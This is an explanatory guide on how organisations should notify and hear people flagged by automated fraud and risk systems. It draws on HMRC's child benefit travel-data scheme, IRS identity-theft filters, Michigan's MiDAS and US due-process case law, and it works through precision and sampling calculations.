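# How to tell people that an automated system has flagged them

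## What an automated flag is and whom it affects

An automated flag is a computer-generated warning that a person, claim, account or message may be fraudulent, ineligible or harmful. Benefits agencies, tax authorities, insurers, banks, social media companies and providers of AI assistants use flags because they handle far more cases than their staff could read. A flag is a reason to check but proves nothing by itself, and many flagged people have done nothing wrong. What happens to them depends largely on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, whether or not it built it.

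### From a data match to an appeal

Joan Petrie, an invented claimant, works part-time in a school kitchen and receives a weekly benefit for her two children. In March she flew abroad to visit her sister and came home by ferry. In June the benefits agency sends its list of claimants to the border ministry, which searches airline passenger lists for the same names and dates of birth. This is a data match, a comparison of records that two bodies collected for different purposes. The search finds Joan's outbound flight but no return flight.

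The agency's software combines that gap with other details on her file, such as how long ago she last confirmed her address, and produces a risk score, the number a system gives a case. Joan's is 74 out of 100. The agency has set its threshold, the cut-off above which the system flags a case, at 60, so the system flags her claim. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this kind of step as an inequality. The answer is "yes" whenever

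p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x̃ stands for the recorded facts about the person, which may differ from the true ones. The model estimates the probability p̂ that she has the property in question (in Joan's case, having moved abroad), and τ is the threshold. Joan's record is wrong, but in another case the record might be right and the estimate poor. Even a perfect estimate is only a probability, so almost any threshold will flag some innocent people, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one.

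Joan's case is a false positive, meaning a flagged case that turns out to be legitimate. How many flagged people are in her position depends on the system's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are what the deployer was looking for. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases the deployer is looking for among everyone screened.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays child benefit, ran a scheme of this kind in 2025. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes each step. In the pilot, the Home Office compared claimants with flight data, without scoring them, and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for twelve weeks or longer. Airlines submit most of these data before departure, so the matches could include people who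 had cancelled their trips. They could also include anyone who flew out and came back by ferry, train or the land border from Ireland.

A person should check each flag before it has any consequence. A caseworker who looked at payroll records would see that the school had paid Joan every month since March, and could close the matter without writing to her. HMRC's experienced staff made this check in the pilot, and it removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout HMRC used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Staff still suspended each payment by hand, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making. That may be true, but a person who only passes on the computer's result adds no evidence to it. For human review to help Joan, the reviewer must reconsider her case and have the evidence, time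 and authority to reverse the outcome.

Joan's caseworker suspends her payment without checking the payroll records or asking her any questions. HMRC did the same with 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, and the rest were still open. An agency can instead provide interim protection, which means keeping a payment, account or service running while it checks a flag. HMRC adopted this approach in its second rollout, from March 2026, giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

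Joan then receives a letter saying that her money has stopped and that she has a month to prove where she lives. HMRC asked its claimants for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor, and it sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area 14 pages with more than 70 questions. If a claimant did not answer, HMRC ended the payments. A claimant who disagreed could request a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at its own decision again, and could appeal after that. Joan finds her ferry receipt and sends it with three payslips, and a second official restores her payments with arrears.

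### Flag, suspicion, finding and decision

Notices often fail to distinguish four things that Joan needs to tell apart. A flag is an event in a computer system. A suspicion is a person's belief that something may be wrong, and automated suspicion means treating someone as a possible wrongdoer because a system flagged them. A finding is a conclusion about the facts that someone reaches after weighing evidence. A decision changes what the person receives or may do. Notices should use different wording for each. In the table, the sentences for a finding and a decision are written as if the evidence had gone against her.

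| What the agency is reporting | A sentence for the letter |
|---|---|
| Flag | "A computer check found a flight out in your name on 3 March and no flight back, but it did not cover ferries, trains or land borders." |
| Suspicion | "You may have moved abroad, so we are asking you where you live, and we have not reached a conclusion." |
| Finding | "We have read your landlord's letter and your employer's reply, and we conclude that you stopped living here on 3 March." |
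| Decision | "We have ended your benefit from 10 March, and you have until 31 July to ask a different official to look at this again." |

A letter from the HMRC scheme shows how easily people can mistake a flag for a finding. *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, an article on the Northern Irish news site The Detail, quotes the letter to a Belfast mother who had flown to Italy and come home through Dublin. HMRC wrote that it had "information that shows that you left the UK" and "no record of your return". Both statements were true, but the missing record meant very little because there are no UK passport checks on the Irish land border. A reader who does not know this will take the missing record as evidence that she stayed away. HMRC had already stopped her payment when it sent the letter.

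Even a finding that someone has moved abroad does not establish fraud. HMRC attributes most fraud and error in child benefit to claimants who have not reported a change in their circumstances, and some of them forgot. Under the US Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, guidance for the states that pay unemployment benefit, a "hit" from a data match cannot establish an overpayment, even if a second database shows the same thing. The state needs confirmation from a source such as the employer or the claimant, and must give the claimant a chance to respond. Only staff may determine that a claimant committed fraud, since this usually means judging credibility and intent. A state may stop payments to someone who ignores a proper request for information, but it may not treat the failure to reply as sufficient grounds for finding that earlier payments were wrong.

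For US federal benefit programmes, the Privacy Act generally bars an agency from suspending a payment because of a computer match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person a notice of its findings and allowed time to contest them. HMRC worked in the opposite order, suspending payments on the basis of little more than a flag.

Official assurances can leave out that a flag may affect someone before any decision is made. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has new powers to make banks report benefit claimants' accounts that meet certain criteria, such as holding more than £16,000. Its *Code of practice on eligibility verification notices* says that banks do not share this information on an assumption of guilt, and that no decision about entitlement will follow automatically from it alone. But the anti-poverty charity CPAG points out that once DWP has identified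 a claimant, it will use its ordinary processes to decide what to do next, and these include suspending payment. A claimant whose money stops at that stage also needs to be told, "We have paused your payment while we check, and we have not decided that you are ineligible."

A British bank may block an account because a payment looks wrong, but it needs stronger evidence to file the customer's name in a fraud database that other firms search. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, and evidence that is clear, relevant and rigorous. An ombudsman applied this test in *DRN-6276164*, a 2026 Financial Ombudsman Service decision about a TSB Bank customer. She required the bank to show more than "mere suspicion or concern" and found that it had, given the fraud reports it had received, the customer's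 swift transfer of the money to another account and his inconsistent explanations.

### What flagged people can lose

For benefit claimants, the loss is regular income. A UK family with two children receives £44.95 a week in child benefit at 2026–27 rates. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* quotes a critic of the HMRC scheme who warned that for a poor household even a short suspension can mean missed rent, debt or a trip to the food bank. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, but that figure is a poor measure of the harm because people had to show financial loss or distress to get any.

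A tax authority that flags a return may hold the refund while it checks the taxpayer's identity or income, leaving the taxpayer without money they may have already committed. An insurer may delay or refuse a flagged claim, so the customer has to pay for the repair or treatment. A record of suspected fraud can also make later insurance more expensive or harder to find.

Banks act on automated flags faster than most organisations do. Someone whose payment is blocked may lose the house they were buying, and a frozen account can cut someone off from both their wages and their rent money. If the bank then closes the account and files a fraud marker, the customer will usually find it difficult to take out new financial products, as the Financial Ombudsman Service notes.

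An online platform may remove a flagged post, show it to fewer people or close the account that posted it. A small trader could lose most of her customers as a result. People flagged while using an AI assistant may be refused an answer they need, or lose their account and the work saved in it. A human reviewer may also read a conversation they thought nobody would see, and in serious cases the provider may contact the police.

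### Adverse action notices and contestability research

US law requires an adverse action notice when a lender refuses credit, or when a consumer report (a file that a specialist company keeps on a person's credit or background) contributes to certain unfavourable decisions. A creditor must state its principal reasons, the main factors that actually counted against the applicant. Lenders have decades of experience in turning scores into reasons for individual people, so these notices are a natural, though partial, model for other deployers. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that they address only the problem of not knowing the reason for a decision. A person may know the reason but be unable to test it, or have evidence but nowhere to take it. She may reach an appeal body that has no standard for deciding when an appeal should succeed, or win her appeal and find that nobody corrects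 the record.

Contestability is a person's practical ability to show that a decision about them is wrong and have it reversed. Researchers in law, philosophy and computer science disagree about how much the word covers. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework. They consider an explanation insufficient without a way to challenge the decision and a process for reviewing it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The wider definition is more useful for someone in Joan's position, because even good information won't help her if nobody is there to act on it.

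### Why a wrongly flagged person needs more than recourse

Much of the technical work on explaining automated decisions aims instead at what researchers call recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise, and it gives her a target. Recourse takes the present decision as correct, while contestability starts from the possibility that it is wrong. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas a person who contests a decision faces an organisation that may prefer its error to stay hidden.

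Recourse would barely help Joan. The system would not have flagged her if she had flown home, so the advice would be to fly both ways next year. That might cost her more than the ferry and would not restore any of the suspended benefit. Because she was eligible all along, she has nothing to improve and needs the agency to undo its mistake.

The same counterfactual helps her somewhat in finding the faulty record, because it shows that she must prove she made the missing return journey. But Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data, and showing people the data is simpler. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend doing this and letting people rerun the model with corrected values. If the correction changes the outcome, a deployer that trusts its own model has no good reason to keep the original one.

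Joan's ferry receipt corrects the record in this way. Her payslips instead add evidence that the system never considered and that bears directly on where she lives. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and it matters most to people whose data are accurate. When a bank customer transfers an unusually large sum to buy a house, every recorded fact may be right and her score may be a fair estimate for transfers of that kind. Even so, she is not a fraudster, and only someone willing to look beyond the recorded data can clear her.

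The evidence a person needs depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they adopt the first, lower standard for contestability. A deployer can also require less evidence for reversal. In autumn 2025 HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. This spared eligible families much paperwork, but the National Audit Office thought the change had probably also lowered the evidence threshold, which would have made it easier for some ineligible claimants to keep their payments.

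## Working out how often a flag is right

Joan's agency stopped her money without knowing how many of the claimants it flagged had moved abroad. A deployer needs that figure before it writes to anyone, because it determines what the letter can fairly say. An official can reasonably write that the agency has strong grounds to think the claimant has left the country if 95% of flags are right. If only 5% are right, that sentence is wrong about nearly everyone who receives it, and staff should look for more evidence before writing to anyone. Managers also need the figure to estimate how many innocent people a suspension would affect and how many replies their office will have to handle.

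### The precision formula

Precision depends on the base rate, the catch rate (the share of fraudulent or harmful cases that the system flags) and the false positive rate (the share of legitimate cases that it flags by mistake):

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The top of the fraction is the correct flags and the bottom is all the flags, each as a share of the cases screened.

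Suppose a benefits agency screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its system correctly flags 90% of those, or 9,000. It also flags 2% of the 990,000 legitimate claims, producing 19,800 false positives. Of the 28,800 flags, 9,000 are right, so precision is 31% and more than two in three flagged claimants have done nothing wrong.

The agency could set a stricter threshold. If the system then caught 60% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the rest, it would produce 6,000 correct flags and 1,980 false positives. Precision would rise to 75%, but the agency would miss 4,000 frauds instead of 1,000. For every extra fraud it missed, it would wrongly flag about six fewer honest claimants. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a missed fraud costs and how a flag affects an innocent person. An agency that only asks flagged people a question can justify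 a looser threshold than one that stops their payments.

Precision falls much further when a system looks for something rare. Suppose a company screens 100 million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its system flags 95% of the harmful messages, or 950, and 0.1% of the harmless ones, or 99,999, so under 1% of the flags are right.

| | Claims, lower threshold | Claims, stricter threshold | Messages |
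|---|---|---|---|
| Cases screened | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Fraudulent or harmful cases | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 6,000 | 950 |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 4,000 | 50 |
| False positives | 19,800 | 1,980 | 99,999 |
| Precision | 31% | 75% | 0.9% |

The message system is the better detector. It is 950 times as likely to flag a harmful message as a harmless one, whereas the claims system, at its lower threshold, is only 45 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as a legitimate one. But harmful messages are a thousand times rarer than fraudulent claims, so a smaller share of the message system's flags are right. For half of them to be right, the company would have to reduce false flags to about one in every 105,000 harmless messages.

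For the same reason, a deployer cannot rely on a precision figure from its supplier or from another agency. At its lower threshold, the claims system would have a precision of 70% if 5% of claims were fraudulent, but only 4% if 0.1% were. High accuracy (the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly) does not show that most flags are right either. The claims system is 98% accurate at the lower threshold, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

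### The IRS's identity theft filters

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, screens tax returns for signs that a thief has filed in someone else's name to collect a refund. When a filter selects a return, the IRS holds the refund and first tries to determine from its own records whether the return is genuine. If it can't, it sends the taxpayer a letter asking them to prove their identity and confirm that they filed the return.

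The IRS's filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Most of the returns selected from 2018 to 2024 were legitimate. The share averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022, then fell to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024, the latest year for which TIGTA gives a rate.

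TIGTA points out that the 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in 2024 were only 1.4% of all the returns people filed. Someone about to file can use that percentage to estimate her chance of being wrongly selected. Once she has received the letter, the estimate rises to 52%, because that is the share of selected returns that were legitimate.

By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns it selected that year, or about 4%. More than 40% of the selections had not been confirmed as either legitimate or theft. Many of these were probably fraudulent, since thieves rarely come forward to verify their identity. Based on the published figures, precision could be anywhere from 4%, if only the confirmed cases were theft, to 48%, if all the unconfirmed ones were too.

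The share of selected returns that are legitimate also varies widely around that average, depending on the kind of return. In 2024 the IRS widened some filters to cover a category they had previously left out, which TIGTA's published report does not identify. Selections in that category rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. If the filters did as well as before on the kind of return they were already selecting, about 62% of the additional selections were legitimate. Over the same period, the legitimate share for all the filters together fell.

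The IRS has a serious argument for tolerating so many wrong flags, because missing a thief's return also hurts an innocent person. The real taxpayer then has to ask a victim assistance unit to sort out the account. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers, puts the average wait there at about 20 months. But when taxpayers proved their identity in response to a letter in 2023 and 2024, the IRS posted their returns within 13 days on average. That average excludes the time people needed to receive the letter, understand it and get through to someone, which TIGTA did not assess.

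Figures for 2026 cover only part of the year. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that by late February the filters had selected 1.3 million returns, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and the IRS had confirmed 19,000 of them as identity theft. By 18 April, selections had reached 2.6 million, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Taxpayers had verified 887,000 of those returns, and the IRS had released another 269,000 based on its own records and confirmed 59,000 as identity theft. So 44% of the selected returns had already turned out to be legitimate, with many people still to reply.

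### When an agency treats silence as guilt

Most of the uncertainty in the IRS figures comes from people who do not reply. Bloomberg Law's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* (2025) reports that the IRS was still waiting for replies to about 1.5 million identity verification requests at the close of the 2025 filing season. That matches the counts in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025), where about 1.5 million of 2.3 million selected returns had no outcome by mid-April. For 2026, subtracting the returns with an outcome from those selected leaves about 1.4 million. Some of those taxpayers had probably only just received their letters, so the number who never reply will be lower.

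Since late 2020 the IRS has generally sent one letter instead of two. If nobody replies, it presumes that a thief filed the return, keeps the refund and eventually archives the return without processing it. *Updated Return Treatment and Tools* (2026), the IRS's instructions for staff, still describes an account marker for a return "deemed Id theft because there was no response to the authentication letter". Staff reverse the marker if the taxpayer later proves their identity.

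Silence is some evidence of theft, but honest people stay silent too. They may have moved house, misunderstood the letter or failed the identity check, and some never receive the letter. The IRS destroys letters returned as undeliverable, which are some of the best evidence that a taxpayer's silence was innocent. People who try to reply by telephone often can't get through. In the 2026 filing season, only 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the identity verification line reached a member of staff.

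The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) describes an experiment with people in this position. Researchers identified more than 88,000 taxpayers who had not proved their identity but whose returns looked genuine. For example, their employers had reported wages for them, and the IRS had not flagged their returns for the following year. In December 2023 the researchers wrote to a random sample of nearly 4,000, offering help with the identity check, and sent a second letter about a month later. Within a year, 7.2% of the sample had proved their identity, compared with 3.1% of the 84,000 who received no letter of this kind. The IRS released $3.8 million in refunds to people in the sample.

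The 7% is the response rate for flagged taxpayers who had already gone nearly three years without completing the check, though Bloomberg Law presented it as the rate for flagged taxpayers in general. Of all the returns the filters stopped in 2021, when most people filed for tax year 2020, more than 61% were legitimate.

The experiment does not show that the remaining 93% of the sample were thieves. About 1,100 of them had apparently changed address or had their letter returned. Callers heard a recorded message warning that a reply might take four weeks, and caseworkers closed some cases too early. Income also mattered, with a median of $16,300 among those who responded and $6,700 among those who did not. The 7.2% is best read as a minimum for the share of honest people in the sample. The gap between the two groups consists of people who could prove their identity but needed another letter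 first.

The same study counted 49,510 returns for tax year 2020 that the IRS had archived because it got no reply and later accepted as legitimate. This count is also a minimum, since it includes only people who eventually came forward. On average, they proved their identity 18 months after their return arrived. In October 2024 the IRS was still holding 1.6 million archived returns from that tax year, with about $4.8 billion in refunds. Many were no doubt fraudulent, but nobody had established how many.

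The benefits agency in the first worked example shows how far silence can distort an estimate. Suppose that none of the 9,000 fraudsters answers the agency's letter, and that 30% of the 19,800 honest claimants don't answer either. If the agency records every silent claimant as a fraudster, it will count 14,940 frauds and report a precision of 52%, when the true figure is 31%. A worse letter would raise the reported precision further, because fewer honest claimants would reply. If developers later train a new model on these records, it may learn to flag people who have recently moved or who are hard to reach by post.

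An agency can make the opposite mistake by counting every case it drops as a proven false positive. This makes its system look less precise than it is, because some of those cases will have been fraudulent. From 2023 to 2025, TIGTA reports, the IRS released almost 634,000 selected returns without authenticating the taxpayers, because further analysis rated the returns unlikely to be identity theft. This spared many people a letter, but it didn't confirm that every return was legitimate.

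### How to get a sound estimate

The deployer has to decide what counts as a correct flag before anyone reviews a case. If it wants to know how many people were dishonest, it has to count fraud separately from honest error. HMRC's child benefit results do not separate the two.

Staff should draw a random sample from all the flags, including those they would normally close without writing to anyone. Cases they have already investigated are a poor substitute because offices tend to start with the highest scores or the largest sums. Appeals are also a poor substitute because the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone flagged.

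Investigators should pursue each sampled case until they have enough evidence for a finding. For a claimant like Joan, that could mean checking payroll records, telephoning her and contacting the school where she works, as well as sending a letter. They should preferably reach their conclusion without seeing the risk score, which might sway them. This would be far too expensive for 28,800 flags, but an agency can do it for 400. The usual 95% margin of error for a random sample is

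margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the precision found in the sample and n is the number of cases. With 400 cases and a precision of 31%, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The agency would need 1,600 cases to halve it.

Some people will not respond even to a determined investigator, and the deployer should count them separately. Suppose that investigators confirm 100 frauds among 400 cases, clear 240 people and cannot resolve the remaining 60. Precision in the sample is then between 25%, if all 60 are innocent, and 40%, if all 60 are fraudsters. Leaving out the 60 gives 29%, but this assumes that they resemble the people who replied. The income gap in the tax year 2020 experiment is a reason to doubt that. The deployer should publish the range and the number of unresolved cases, and it can narrow the range by investigating those cases further. Both limits also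 have a margin of error, because a different sample would have given slightly different ones.

A single figure for the whole system can still mislead an official writing to one person. In the claims example, raising the threshold removes 20,820 flags, of which only 3,000 are correct. The 31% average therefore combines a high-scoring band, in which 75% of flags are correct, with a lower band, in which 14% are. If the stricter threshold were a score of 80, Joan's 74 would put her in the lower band. An official who relied on the average would think her flag more than twice as likely to be correct as it was.

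Staff need to sample enough cases from each band to measure it properly, then weight each band's result by its number of flags when combining them. If they investigated 200 cases from each band and pooled the results without weighting, they would report an overall precision of about 45%, which is far too high.

Deployers should also report precision for different groups of people, because it can vary even when the system's error rates are the same for everyone. At the lower threshold, with its 90% catch rate and 2% false positive rate, 48% of flags will be right in a group where 2% of claims are fraudulent, but only 18% will be right in a group where 0.5% are. Error rates may also differ between groups. For example, a search of airline records will produce more false positives among people who live near a ferry port or a land border.

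A simple random sample may contain too few people from a small group to estimate how often flags are right for that group. The Taxpayer Advocate Service dealt with this kind of problem through stratified sampling, dividing its population by state and income before drawing names. A deployer can do the same with any group it has reason to worry about, and should report the number of unresolved cases for each. If poorer people are less likely to reply, an agency that counts people who don't reply as correctly flagged will overstate its precision most for them.

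To learn about the frauds that the system missed, staff also have to investigate a large random sample of unflagged cases. At the lower threshold, only about one unflagged claim in 970 is fraudulent, so a sample of 1,000 would probably include no more than two frauds.

The measured error rate also depends on when the flags are counted. By mid-April 2026 the IRS had cleared 28% of the returns selected by its filters for other kinds of refund fraud, down from 42% a year earlier. That could mean the filters were catching more fraud, or only that the IRS was taking longer to check. A deployer can avoid this ambiguity by following all the flags from one period until staff have closed them or formally listed them as unresolved.

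An organization should re-estimate how often its flags are right whenever a filter, threshold or data source changes. The IRS's identity theft selections fell from 3.4 million in the 2024 filing season to 2.3 million in 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service attributes this partly to the correction of several filter errors, one of which had misclassified returns claiming a fuel tax credit. An estimate made before the correction would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of the letters the IRS sent afterward.

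## Deciding what a flagged person is owed

Suppose Joan's agency has found that only 14% of the flags in her score band are right. It still has to decide whether to tell her about the flag, and whether to hear her answer before it acts. Doing both takes staff time, and some people will lie when they answer. The arguments for doing both anyway are based on accuracy, respect for the person and people's willingness to accept the result.

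### Why tell people and listen to them

A flagged person often has facts that the system lacks. Joan has a ferry receipt that nobody at the border ministry knows about. The strongest objection to asking her is that a deployer could look for such facts itself, without troubling her or relying on the word of someone it suspects. This is better for everyone when it works, and payroll records would have cleared Joan. But in HMRC's pilot, checking payroll records removed only 12% of the matches. The agency also does not have to take a claimant's word, because it can ask for evidence such as Joan's receipt and confirm it with the ferry company.

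Answers can also reveal faults that affect other people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on contesting government AI decisions, points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run. If 50 claimants send in ferry receipts, the agency learns that its airline data don't reliably show who has come home.

As the deployer's own evidence improves, hearing from everyone it flags corrects fewer mistakes, so accuracy becomes a weaker reason to do it. But suspicion is a burden even when it costs the person no money, because she has to gather documents, explain her private life to a stranger and wait for the outcome. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a paper on AI in the courts, describes theories in which contesting a decision has value beyond correcting errors. In these theories, letting people contest a decision respects their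 dignity, either as rational agents who can answer for themselves or as members of a community. On either view, an organisation that treats someone as a possible cheat owes her a justification.

One objection to telling people about flags that nobody acts on is that the flag does them no harm and the notice worries them. This is convincing when a caseworker closes a flag the same day and it has no further effect. It is much less convincing when the flag stays on file and raises the person's risk score next year, because she then bears the consequences without knowing the cause. US constitutional law requires less than the ethical argument supports. As Citron notes in *Technological Due Process* (2008), the Supreme Court has refused to apply due process to reputational harm unless the person also loses some liberty or property.

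Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people accept adverse outcomes more readily when they consider the process fair, and that having a say makes it seem fairer. A deployer that listens may therefore face fewer disputes. Unfortunately, having a say can make a process seem fairer even when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. Their ratings of the procedure's fairness were still higher than those of students who could not comment at all, though lower than those of students who commented beforehand.

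An agency could exploit this by using a sympathetic telephone line to make people content with wrong decisions. Joan should not accept the loss of a benefit she is entitled to, however politely the agency listens. Helping people accept a decision is a good reason to conduct a hearing courteously and explain the result, but only if the hearing can change that result.

These arguments all concern individuals, whereas US proposals for regulating AI have focused on whole systems. Supporters of that approach can fairly say that fixing one filter may help more people than thousands of appeals. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for both system-wide regulation and an individual right modelled on due process.

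### Goldberg v. Kelly

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City residents on welfare challenged the way the city ended their payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the recipient was ineligible, the city sent a letter giving its reasons and allowing seven days to request a review by a more senior official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person until a hearing held after the payments had stopped.

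Justice Brennan (1970), in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, found nothing unconstitutional in the city's letter but held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped the money. Otherwise an eligible recipient might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to find food and rent money would leave him less able to fight the decision. Brennan thought a written statement was inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively, and because they could not respond in a letter to concerns the official raised later. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against him.

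Recipients were entitled to notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and a lawyer if they chose to hire one. An impartial official had to decide the case and explain the decision and the evidence for it, but the hearing did not have to resemble a full trial. The city objected that hearings were expensive and that it would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Brennan acknowledged some extra cost but gave more weight to the needs of eligible recipients, adding that the state also had an interest in paying them correctly. Justice Black dissented, partly because of the expense.

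### The Mathews test

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused a similar hearing to a man on disability benefits. The state agency had sent Eldridge a questionnaire and got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and invited further evidence. He replied that it already had enough evidence, and his benefits stopped. In its opinion, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Court set out three factors for deciding how much process the government owes.

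One factor is the private interest at stake. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so a recipient may have savings, family income or other support. It acknowledged that the hardship could still be significant, because someone too disabled to work can't easily find a temporary job and an appeal took more than a year. This factor therefore covers how much money the person loses, how long the loss lasts and what else they have to live on.

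Another factor is how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk. Eldridge's eligibility depended mainly on medical reports, which the Court considered easier to assess on paper than a welfare claimant's credibility. He could also see the whole file and answer the agency's reasons before it stopped his money. A hearing would have added relatively little for him, but it would add far more for someone like Joan, who has seen no evidence and had no chance to reply.

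The two sides gave the Court reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. It was right to be cautious, because neither rate measures how often the original decisions were wrong. Nobody had re-examined the cases of people who did not appeal.

The remaining factor is the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. In Eldridge's case, this meant the cost of holding more hearings and of paying ineligible people while they waited for one. The Court said that because a benefits programme has limited resources, the money might come from deserving claimants.

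A deployer can apply the test with rough numbers, although it has no formula. Suppose the agency from the earlier examples suspends all 28,800 claims that its system flags at the lower threshold, 19,800 of them wrongly. Suppose also that a telephone call before each suspension costs £15 and would clear 60% of the honest claimants. The calls would cost £432,000 and prevent 11,880 wrongful suspensions. If they also delayed action on the 9,000 fraudulent claims by a week, the agency would pay out another £404,550, or £44.95 per claim. The total is about £70 for each wrongful suspension prevented, which seems worth paying to spare families a wait of weeks for their money.

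Some scholars reject this kind of calculation. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights because some utilitarian calculation predicts they would be better off. Still, no agency can afford unlimited hearings. The sensible compromise is to use the calculation to decide how elaborate the process should be, but never whether to provide one. This is consistent with *Mathews*, in which the Court affirmed that a person must receive some form of hearing before the loss of property becomes final.

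Citron argues that when courts decide whether to order an examination of an automated system, they should count the benefit to all future cases, because a test limited to one case includes the whole cost and only a tiny part of the benefit. An expert examination of the system's code might cost $200,000, and no court would order that for a dispute over $2,000. But if the same fault affects 20,000 people, the examination costs $10 for each of them, and the correction costs almost nothing to repeat. Citron also warns that hearing officers tend to presume that computers are right. If so, a hearing reduces the risk of error less than a court might expect, unless the officer can see how the system reached its result.

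Neither *Goldberg* nor *Mathews* gives a bank customer or a social media user any rights against the company. The constitutional guarantee restricts "governmental decisions" that deprive people of liberty or property, so private deployers legally owe only what statutes, regulators and contracts require. This is reasonable to some extent, because a customer can often go elsewhere and a company should have some freedom to choose whom it deals with. But someone with a fraud marker in a shared database can't easily go elsewhere, and an innocent person with a frozen account may be just as desperate as one whose welfare has stopped. The ethical arguments therefore apply to companies too, and the *Mathews* factors are useful for deciding what they owe people, even where no court will apply them.

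### How Michigan's MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that it cost $47 million. Until August 2015, the system could flag a claimant, find that she had committed fraud and begin collecting money from her, all without a human decision.

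MiDAS compared what claimants reported with their employers' records. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a worker's income for a quarter evenly across every week. If a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining seven, MiDAS would credit him with $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and his seven truthful reports would appear false.

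The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, according to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Many of these accounts were dormant. The questionnaire did not explain the suspicion, and one question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Certain answers produced an automatic finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply within ten days. When a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS presumes that a thief has used the taxpayer's name, whereas MiDAS accused the claimant of fraud. The state then demanded repayment with interest and penalties of up to 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017), and took money from wages and tax refunds.

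The notices failed even some people who received them. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge Lawson found that the forms did not adequately tell claimants that the agency was accusing them of fraud. Some realised it only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group. Anyone who called the collections unit to dispute the finding had to hang up and dial another number, because the agency did not transfer calls between its helplines.

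Grant Bauserman understood the accusation and challenged it on time, but his appeal did not stop the agency from taking his money before the case was resolved. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. His appeal went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. That September it concluded that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings void and returned the money.

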